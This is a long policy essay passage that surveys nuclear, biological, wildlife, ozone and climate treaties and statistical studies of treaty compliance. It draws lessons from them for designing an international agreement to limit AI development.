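The **partial test ban** of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States then had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Each country could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests because the two could not agree on inspections. It had little effect on their own weapons programmes, and both carried out more tests after it than before. It did reduce radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public, and Kennedy hoped it would make it harder for other states to develop nuclear weapons.

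The United States **renounced biological weapons** on its own in November 1969. President Nixon's advisers considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a state with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon did not wait for an inspection system, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An accidental release of anthrax from one of its plants killed at least 60 people in 1979. The United States kept to its decision because it did not want the weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did, much as the leader in the race model by Roussel and colleagues pauses even if the laggard races.

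The United States and the Soviet Union signed **SALT I**, the first strategic arms limitation agreement, and the **Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty** in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear missiles. SALT I froze launchers at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower number because it had more bombers and more than twice as many warheads. The ABM Treaty limited each side to two small sites for shooting down missiles, and later to one. Such defences worked poorly and were likely to provoke the other side into building more missiles. Each side could count the other's launchers and radars by satellite, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

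The agreements did not limit missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, a technology in which the United States led. Both countries then added thousands of warheads without exceeding the limit on launchers. Negotiators had limited launchers, which satellites could count, and development shifted to warheads, which satellites could not count. AI laboratories under a cap on training runs could similarly turn to better algorithms.

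Low military value was a factor in each of these limits, though a weapon is easily judged useless after a state has given it up. The evidence is strongest for biological weapons, because officials judged them to be of little use before giving them up. Capital ships in 1922 and nuclear missiles in 1972 were limited even though they were central to military power. In both cases, the leading states had a near-equal rival and weapons that were easy to count. Fear that a weapon will spread seems to help, but the test ban shows that it isn't enough.

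### Refusals and exits

The **Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty** of 1996 would have locked in an advantage for the United States, which had stopped explosive testing in 1992 and had data from over a thousand tests. The Senate nevertheless rejected it in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, when it needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that old warheads might become unreliable and that very small tests could escape detection, and many Republicans did not want to give President Clinton a victory.

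The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. The rule was meant to ensure that every nuclear-capable state joined, but it gives each of the 44 a veto.

President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the **ABM Treaty**. He wanted defences against missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran, so fear of proliferation, which had been a reason for earlier limits, was now a reason to abandon one. Russia, no longer an equal, abandoned another arms treaty in response, but it also signed a new one with Bush before the withdrawal took effect. The withdrawal is a clear historical example of a point from the repeated game described earlier, that a strong state is hard to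 deter because it loses little if an agreement breaks down. Leaving may have harmed the United States later, since President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences.

The **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty** of 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles and required strict inspections. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The United States left in 2019 because Russia had deployed a missile the treaty banned. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles in large numbers. Verification had worked in that American intelligence found the violation, but this did not make Russia comply.

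**New START** capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. President Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits, and his secretary of state called for a new agreement that included China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). No negotiations had begun by December.

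Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning Trump had said that when he asked China to stop building, China had responded by asking whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. But Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates.

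Outside estimates put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads in 2025. A common cap of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal, while a common cap of 600 would require the United States and Russia to remove more than half their deployed strategic warheads. Fixed ratios would avoid both problems but would give China a lower limit than its rivals, which is what Japan resented in the 1930s. The two strongest states managed nuclear agreements for decades, but adding a third, weaker rival has made an agreement harder to reach.

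### Paying states to disarm

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia would supply Ukrainian nuclear power stations with fuel made from uranium like that in the warheads, and the United States promised at least $175 million towards the cost of disarmament.

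The three governments arranged the exchange in stages. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to ship at least 200 warheads and Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Either side could stop if the other did. This part of the agreement worked, and the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees" because they were not offering to fight for Ukraine. If a dispute arose, the parties only had to consult. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, and its veto prevented the Security Council from acting.

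It is uncertain whether keeping the warheads would have prevented this. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that the warheads were Ukraine's only reliable protection against Russia. But Ukraine could not launch them without first gaining control of the codes or rebuilding the weapons, and it lacked the time and money to do either. The United States and Russia might have isolated it in the meantime. The deal may have been the best Ukraine could get, even if it gave Ukraine too little in return.

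Under the **Agreed Framework**, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea shut down its plutonium reactor, stopped building two larger ones and let the IAEA monitor the sites. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and arranged for an international group, paid for mainly by South Korea and Japan, to build two power reactors less suited to making bombs. The target date for the reactors was 2003, and North Korea would have to satisfy the IAEA about its past activities before it received their main nuclear components.

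The agreement stopped North Korea's known plutonium production for eight years, but both sides fell short. Republicans, who won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, disliked paying for the oil, and some deliveries arrived late. The builders did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. After American officials confronted it in October 2002, the oil shipments stopped. Within about three months, North Korea had expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and left the NPT.

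North Korea could return to its programme so quickly because it had kept its reactor and spent fuel. The United States had supplied some oil and lost time, and South Korea and Japan had paid for a half-built power station. Ukraine had given up its warheads and could not get them back. It had received fuel and money in return, but the security promise had no end date, and Russia could break it at any time once the weapons were gone.

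The weaker party is therefore safer if it gives up its leverage in steps and receives something it can keep at each step. This approach protects the stronger party less, as North Korea's restart shows. In AI, even a temporary freeze could be hard to reverse. A middle power that stopped developing its own models in exchange for access to American ones would keep its engineers for a while, but catching up would become more expensive each year. If Washington then cut off access, as it briefly did for foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the middle power might have no programme worth restarting.

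## Unequal obligations and payments in the fur seal, ozone and climate treaties

A 1911 treaty on the northern fur seal gave the countries it paid a stake in how well the agreement worked, which US payments of oil to North Korea and cash to Ukraine did not. The seals come ashore to breed on a few islands in the North Pacific. The United States, Russia and Japan owned these islands and could kill surplus young males there without shrinking the herds. Canadian and Japanese crews hunted the seals at sea. This *pelagic sealing* killed nursing females as well as males, and many sank before the hunters could recover them. The largest herd, on America's Pribilof Islands, fell from perhaps two million or more in the 1860s to around 200,000.

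The United States first tried to stop the hunt by force, seizing Canadian ships in the Bering Sea during the 1880s. In 1893, an arbitration tribunal ruled that the United States had no exclusive rights there. In 1897, the United States signed the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* with Japan and Russia. The agreement also needed Britain, which conducted Canada's foreign policy, but Britain refused to join.

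The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* (1911) brought Britain in by paying for its restraint. All four states banned their citizens from hunting seals at sea north of the 30th parallel. In return, the owners of the islands shared the skins they took on land:

| Herd | United States | Russia | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 70% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
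| Russian | 0% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Japanese | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

The shares applied to the value of the skins as well as their number, so an owner could not hand over only the worst ones. The United States also advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each and recovered the money by keeping some of the skins it owed them. It guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in years when it stopped the hunt to let the herd recover. These guarantees lapsed if the herd fell below 100,000.

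Canada and Japan would now earn more as the herds grew. If they had received only a single payment, they could have kept it and gone back to hunting. The convention also made cheating harder. Any party's navy could seize an offending ship, although only the ship's own country could try the crew. The parties also banned imports of skins that lacked an official mark. London was the centre of the fur trade, so even hunters from outside the four countries would have struggled to sell their catch.

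By the 1940s the Pribilof herd had grown to well over a million. The treaty contributed to this, as did the United States' decision to stop commercial killing on the islands for five years from 1912. Without the treaty, the United States would have had little reason to spare seals that other countries' crews could then shoot. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1940, complaining that the seals were eating its fish, and the treaty ended the next year. The *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* replaced it in 1957, with the Soviet Union, Canada, Japan and the United States as parties.

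An AI agreement could copy this payment by giving states a share of the income from jointly controlled models as long as they did not build their own. Regulating sealing was easier, however, because the treaty had only four parties, seals offered no military advantage, and the richest state was paying others to stop rather than being asked to stop itself.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

Manufacturers once widely used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production and use of CFCs.

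Rich states had to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. The United States had proposed a cut of 95% and the European Community a freeze. Later amendments required rich states to phase out CFCs completely by 1996, with a few exemptions.

Developing countries could delay each step by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. They could increase their use in the meantime, but not beyond that limit. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a report by the protocol's expert panel, sets out their later schedule, which froze CFC use in 1999, cut it by half by 2005 and by 85% by 2007, and ended it in 2010. Developing countries therefore had the same final duty as rich ones, with a fixed deadline for meeting it.

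The protocol also restricted trade with states that stayed out. It banned parties from importing CFCs from these states from 1990 and from exporting CFCs to them from 1993. The parties later stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs from outsiders. A state that hadn't joined was exempt from these restrictions if it showed that it was complying with the protocol anyway. Since the main producers had joined, any other outsider would have had to make its own CFCs and would have lost its best markets for the goods that used them. The restrictions also made it pointless for a company to move its factories to a country without CFC limits.

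### Why the United States led

The United States had accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the 1970s, yet it pushed for deeper cuts than most other producers wanted. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes this largely to its own costs and benefits. He uses estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in billions of 1985 dollars:

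| | All parties comply | United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Cost to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. On these figures, the United States would have recovered its costs 65 times over by acting alone. Its own cuts were therefore worthwhile without a treaty, but participation by others would nearly triple the gain.

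The EPA published its final *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) almost a year after governments signed the protocol, so the table can't show what persuaded them. But White House economists had reached a similar result during the negotiations. Thomas Moore's *Ozone Background Paper*, a memorandum of May 1987, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people alive then or born by 2075. It valued this benefit at about $1.3 trillion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion. It estimated that a further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives.

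These estimates helped settle a dispute within the government. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), President Reagan overruled members of his Cabinet and sided with the EPA and the State Department. But American negotiators had already proposed near-total cuts, so the analysis probably helped preserve that position rather than create it.

Two other conditions made it easier for the United States to lead. It had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a lawsuit obliged the EPA to decide in 1987 whether to restrict other uses. American producers therefore faced possible limits at home that their European competitors would escape, and a treaty would remove that disadvantage. The American producers had also made progress on substitutes by 1986. Britain, by contrast, worried about the effect on its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries.

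Critics thought the official cost estimates were far too low. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* put the cost of a complete phase-out at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. It covers a faster phase-out than the EPA's table, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but its highest estimate is only about a fourteenth of the benefit the EPA expected if the United States acted alone. Sunstein reports that the actual cost was lower than the EPA had forecast.

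### What China and India got for joining

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They used few CFCs, but both planned to put refrigerators into hundreds of millions of homes. If each had grown to the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, together they would have used about 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world use in 1986. That would have cancelled most of the cut that rich countries had promised. The threat of such growth was credible because CFCs were cheap and easy to make, and the two countries' large home markets made trade limits less harmful to them.

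China and India said they would join the ozone treaty only if rich states paid for the switch to substitutes. The United States at first opposed a new fund, but accepted one shortly before a meeting in London in June 1990, insisting that it set no precedent for other problems. The parties agreed to provide $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if other countries, chiefly China and India, joined. They also wrote into the treaty that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on rich countries providing money and technology. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

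The fund pays the *incremental cost* (the extra expense) of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. It pays in instalments under multi-year agreements, with independent checks on whether the country has met its targets. For some projects it holds back 10% of the money until the final year. Rich and developing countries have equal votes on the committee that approves projects.

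Rich countries agreed to new contributions of about $5.2 billion to the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund for 1991 to 2026. They divide the bill using the United Nations' scale for its own budget. In the first three years, that scale capped any one country's share at 25%, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Multilateral Fund for the financial mechanism*. The fund reports in *Pioneering environmental change* that it has given $4.5 billion to 144 developing countries. These sums are very small by the standards of AI, since all 36 years of contributions come to less than 1% of what four American technology companies plan to spend in 2026.

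Nearly every state eventually joined the ozone treaty, and the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. It's hard to tell how much of this success came from the payments and how much from the trade limits, since governments faced both at once. India's and China's bargaining suggests the payments mattered most for large developing countries. Small countries had less to offer and depended more on trade, so they had weaker reasons to hold out.

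Compliance hasn't been perfect. Scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had stopped falling as expected after 2012, and traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. In November 2026 the parties were still discussing a gap between reported emissions of another gas, HFC-23, and the amount that instruments measure in the air. These instruments can detect a violation from outside the country responsible, but a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

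### When a developing country stops being one

In the ozone fund's first years, China's share on the United Nations scale of assessments was 0.79%. In 2026 its share of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's budget was 20%, just behind America's 22%, according to the FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). But China still counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, so it owes the ozone fund nothing and has received more from it than any other state.

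The consequences have been limited because China's duties tightened on schedule, even though its status stayed the same. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes for CFCs that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The amendment divides developing countries into two groups. China and most others froze their HFC use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf Arab states must freeze theirs in 2028 and cut it by 85% by 2047. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are on this slowest timetable, although they are among the world's richest countries per person.

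For India's group, these cuts start from a baseline that depends partly on average HFC use in 2024–2026, years that were still in the future when governments made the deal. A country that used more in those years would get a larger allowance afterwards. An AI agreement that based national limits on future compute would likewise reward states for building data centres before the count. Negotiators could avoid this by using a past year, but that would write the current American lead into the agreement.

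Nevertheless, the HFC limits seem to be working. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use peaked in 2023, and that both began to fall in developing countries the same year. However, funding is falling short. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the expert panel estimated the fund's needs for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. New contributions fell by almost a third from the previous period, to $360 million.

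### Fixed lists in the climate treaties

The United Nations climate convention of 1992 rests on the principle of *common but differentiated responsibilities*. Every state shares the duty to protect the climate, but what each must do depends on how much it has contributed to the problem and how much it can afford. The convention applied this principle through two lists, one of the industrialised and formerly communist states that should take the lead in limiting emissions, and a shorter one of the rich states that should pay. No state could be added to the first list without its consent, and some, such as South Korea and Singapore, became rich without joining it.

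The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave binding targets only to states on the longer list. They were to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. The United States accepted a cut of 7%, Japan 6% and the European Union 8%. China and India had no targets.

Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit rich countries' emissions without also requiring scheduled commitments from developing countries "within the same compliance period". Sunstein notes that the Montreal Protocol would have failed this test, because it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The Senate had approved that treaty with no votes against, so unequal duties alone don't explain the opposition to Kyoto. Senators were willing to let poorer countries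 act later when the treaty was cheap for the United States and set a date for those countries to begin.

The expected costs of the Kyoto climate treaty were very different from those of the ozone treaty. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it benefits of about $12 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on how one values distant or catastrophic harm. Replying to Sunstein, the economists Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan argued that the United States was more likely to act if it saw climate policy as insurance against catastrophe. That argument may apply better to AI, where the main fear is an irreversible disaster.

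President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol then could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. The ratifying states had to include listed countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and the United States alone had produced 36%.

Russia had already obtained generous terms. Its target allowed it to emit as much as it had in 1990, but its emissions had fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed, so it could sell its surplus permits to countries that were over their limits. The surplus was a side payment that didn't appear in anyone's budget. It also weakened the treaty, because a buyer could use Russian permits instead of cutting its own emissions. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry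 into the World Trade Organization.

The Kyoto Protocol set no limits on trade with non-members. A party that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next commitment period, but it could avoid this by leaving. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice in 2011 and left a year later.

Meanwhile, emissions from the exempt countries grew. China passed the United States as the largest emitter around 2006. Between 1990 and 2012, its yearly carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 7 billion tonnes, several times the total cut Kyoto required of the listed countries.

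### Self-chosen pledges and American exits

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced the lists with pledges. Every state chooses its own target and submits a new one every five years, but has no legal duty to achieve it. On the last day of the conference, the United States insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the clause on rich countries setting economy-wide targets. This let President Obama join without seeking the Senate's consent.

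What one president could join, another could leave:

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Obama joins Paris, on the same day as China |
| June 2017 | Trump announces withdrawal, which takes effect in November 2020 |
| February 2021 | Biden rejoins |
| January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal |
| January 2026 | The second withdrawal takes effect, and Trump orders an exit from the 1992 convention |

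The US exit from the convention is due to take effect in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). It could last longer than the US exits from the Paris Agreement, because a future president might need a new Senate vote to rejoin the convention, though lawyers disagree about this. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement.

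For a second year, the United States sent no delegation to the annual climate talks, held in Turkey in November 2026. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that the United States has also stopped paying to help vulnerable countries. Democrats had just won control of Congress when the talks took place. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) describes visiting lawmakers and governors promising that the country would return "with humility", though they can't make it return while Trump is president.

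Other countries have largely carried on. A draft of the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) counted 167 parties that had submitted new pledges, although the talks ended without agreement on a wider "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Their continued cuts limit the damage from the American departure but also weaken the incentive to stay, since the United States benefits from those cuts either way. Even so, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports a UN estimate that the world will warm by 2.6°C this century if the remaining pledges are kept, 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate a year earlier. The report attributes part of the worsening outlook to the abandoned American pledge.

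### Which of these conditions AI shares

The two regimes differed in almost every respect that might matter to a dominant state:

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the United States | $21 billion | About $325 billion under Kyoto |
| Expected benefit to the United States from acting alone | $1,373 billion | Close to nothing |
| Penalty for outsiders | Loss of trade in CFCs and products containing them | None |
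| Duties of developing countries | The same cuts, about a decade later, with help to pay for them | None under Kyoto, self-chosen under Paris |
| Could duties change as states grew? | Yes, by schedule, though the categories barely changed | Not under Kyoto, voluntarily under Paris |

**Cost** is the condition on which AI most resembles climate change. American companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the activity that an agreement would limit, whereas CFCs were a small part of the chemical industry. CFC producers could also sell the substitutes. AI companies would be in a similar position if they could earn most of their revenue from systems that stayed below the dangerous level. Parrack suggests that the United States could shift compute from research to everyday use, which would be a step toward that, but the companies racing to build the next model aren't persuaded.

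**The benefit from acting alone** is uncertain because it depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, or from any advanced system, as Gan assumes. No estimate of this benefit for AI is as widely accepted as the ozone figures were inside the US government by 1988. Better evidence on this point might do more than any payment to persuade the United States to join.

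**Penalties for outsiders** are easier to design for AI than for greenhouse gases, because chips and access to models can be withheld. Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a version of the Montreal Protocol's trade limits in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify that a country regulates AI properly. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. This would put heavy pressure on most states but much less on the United States, which designs the chips. Europe made large quantities of CFCs, so the ozone parties could have managed without American supplies, but members of an AI agreement without the United States would have to give up most of the world's best hardware.

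The climate convention's categories of countries would be the hardest part to copy in an AI agreement. China calls itself a developing country in UN negotiations, and a list based on national income or on the groups of 1992 would exempt it, though it is one of the two leading AI powers. The climate principle bases obligations on both responsibility and capability, and capability fits AI better. Rich states' responsibility for climate change rests on more than a century of emissions that are still in the air, and past AI training has left no comparable stock of harm. But only a few states could build a dangerous frontier model, and they are also the ones best able to pay for safety research and inspections.

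Proposals to help poorer countries with AI have so far concentrated on access. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, recommended a global fund to give them compute, data and training. A UN resolution sponsored by China called for similar help the same year. Like the Montreal fund, these proposals would have richer countries help poorer ones, but the Montreal fund paid countries to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals and checked that they had done so. An AI fund could similarly limit access to countries that accept inspections or stay below a training limit.

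The most serious objection to lighter duties for a fast-rising state is that they may defeat the agreement's purpose. Suppose a treaty froze American compute and exempted China, which began with a seventh as much. If China's compute grew at the recent world rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would match America's in about 20 months. Export controls would probably slow that growth, but no American government could rely on them to do so. China took decades to become the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, and even that was fast enough to destroy support for Kyoto in the Senate.

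Whether a grace period is tolerable also depends on the kind of harm. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, and the damage builds up gradually. The parties could therefore tolerate ten years of modest growth in poor countries' CFC use as long as the world total was falling. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, a delay for a state close to the frontier could be disastrous, while a delay for a state far behind would add almost no risk. This favours basing different obligations on a capability threshold rather than giving all "developing" countries a grace period. For instance, India could be exempt from inspections of frontier training today and become subject to them as soon as one of its laboratories planned a run above the threshold, without anyone having to renegotiate its status.

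## Statistical studies of treaty design, compliance and withdrawal

The ozone and climate treaties differed in cost, penalties, payments and timing, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Single cases can also mislead because governments mostly sign treaties they already expect to keep. Researchers call this problem *selection*, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. If a hundred states signed a treaty that required nothing new of them, all hundred would comply, but this wouldn't show that the treaty had changed their behavior.

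### High compliance and shallow treaties

In the early 1990s several scholars argued that enforcement matters little to international agreements. Abram Chayes, who had been the US State Department's legal adviser during the Intelsat negotiations, and Antonia Handler Chayes observed that states generally keep their treaties even though punishment is rare. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or unexpected economic and social change, and recommended clearer procedures, technical help and more openness.

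Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that the compliance record would look the same if states avoided demanding treaties. They compared judging cooperation by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes, since an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can keep the count low by playing easier music.

Their model shows why deep treaties need more enforcement. Two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more if only the other does. As the cuts get larger, this temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will last if a cheater faces two rounds of retaliation. Even if retaliation never ends, the deepest cut that will last is about 37%. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but the pattern is general. A dominant state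 loses less than others when an agreement breaks down, so a treaty that includes one would have to be shallower or reward it more for staying.

Downs and colleagues then looked at American arms control agreements since 1945 and judged most of them to be close to what the parties already planned. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. The INF Treaty and the first START treaty made much deeper cuts without strong penalties, but the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so earlier Soviet plans are a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they deepened their commitments. Under the old trade rules, an accused state could block a ruling against it. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) rules that replaced them in 1995, retaliation goes ahead unless the members unanimously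 reject it.

They also classed the Montreal Protocol as shallow, citing economists who found that it mostly codified cuts that producers were already willing to make. This may be fair to the original 1987 text, but it fits the later, stricter protocol less well.

Their example of oil tankers is more encouraging. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges were between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. An AI agreement could similarly regulate chips, which are easier to check than how people use them. But foreign governments can detain tankers because tankers have to visit their ports, and they could not do the same to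 a data centre in the United States.

Downs and colleagues estimated the depth of treaties case by case, not with a statistical test, and they acknowledged that any estimate of what states would have done without a treaty is crude.

### Did signing change anything?

The best-known attempt to measure selection concerns Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. They can't formally withdraw the promise, and the IMF doesn't reward acceptance or punish refusal. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997.

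Countries that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for countries that had not. Richer and more stable economies are more likely to accept the article and have less need for restrictions, so the political scientist Beth Simmons adjusted for economic conditions. She reported in 2000 that the commitment made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

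Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that this estimate was still too high because some causes can't be measured, such as a government's new commitment to open markets, which tends to lead it both to remove restrictions and to sign. The timing supports this argument, since the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% starting about four years before they signed, and the IMF usually encouraged countries to accept Article VIII only after they had removed most restrictions.

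To allow for unmeasured causes, von Stein estimated three equations together: which countries sign, which signatories restrict payments, and which non-signatories do. Signatories that were more willing to sign than their circumstances predicted were also less likely than predicted to restrict payments, with a correlation of −0.53. Once the model allowed for this, the commitment reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that the treaty mainly *screens* countries, by admitting those that will comply anyway, and does little to *constrain* them.

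Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied to von Stein that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and make them more reluctant to break the rules in a crisis. They also objected that one variable in von Stein's model identified countries that had already signed. It therefore predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the method's estimates unreliable. When they ran the model with and without the correction for hidden causes, the effect in the first two years changed by only about 4 points. Other choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restriction, explained most of the difference from the original result.

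Their own method was *matching*, which compares each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. They followed 66 countries from four years before signing to one year after, and drew comparisons from 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not sign. They matched countries on their past restrictions and their estimated likelihood of signing, which was based partly on signs of a commitment to open markets, such as membership of the world trade system.

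| Comparison | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Signatories and non-signatories, no adjustment | 50 points |
| Simmons (2000), adjusted for economic conditions | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein, also adjusted for hidden causes | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries | 24 points in the year after signing |

Matching can't rule out hidden differences between countries that look alike, and the 95% confidence interval for the 24-point estimate runs from 4 to 43. The exchange therefore supports some effect in the first year or two, but its size is uncertain. The exchange also doesn't settle how to interpret good behaviour before signing. Von Stein treats such behaviour as a sign that countries would have complied anyway, while Simmons and Hopkins suggest that some countries changed their policies early because they planned to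 sign, which would be an effect of the treaty.

### Which kinds of treaty have worked

Steven Hoffman and colleagues looked for patterns across many treaties in a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders. Only 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to pool their results, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

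The Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary by Hoffman's research group, divides the results into six fields. Trade and finance treaties had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security produced no measurable progress overall.

The team also compared four treaty features: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Only enforcement was associated with better results. This casts doubt on AI agreements that require states to publish information but provide no response to what it reveals. Inspections could still be useful, since states can't punish a breach that nobody has found.

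*Does the WTO promote trade?* supports the trade result. It pooled 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and found that membership of the WTO or its predecessor increased trade on average, although the estimates varied widely with the method used. Trade agreements have an advantage over most others because a country harmed by a breach can raise its own tariffs in response.

Pooling studies makes the average more precise but does not remove any bias the studies share. States choose whether to include penalties, and they may accept them mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, so some of the compliance attributed to penalties may come from that prior intention. The pooled studies also measure very different things, and some successes are hard to measure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's main benefit would be that some states did not build nuclear weapons, so the lack of a measurable effect among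 security treaties is weak evidence that they failed. An average also does not show whether penalties that influence a typical member would influence the strongest one.

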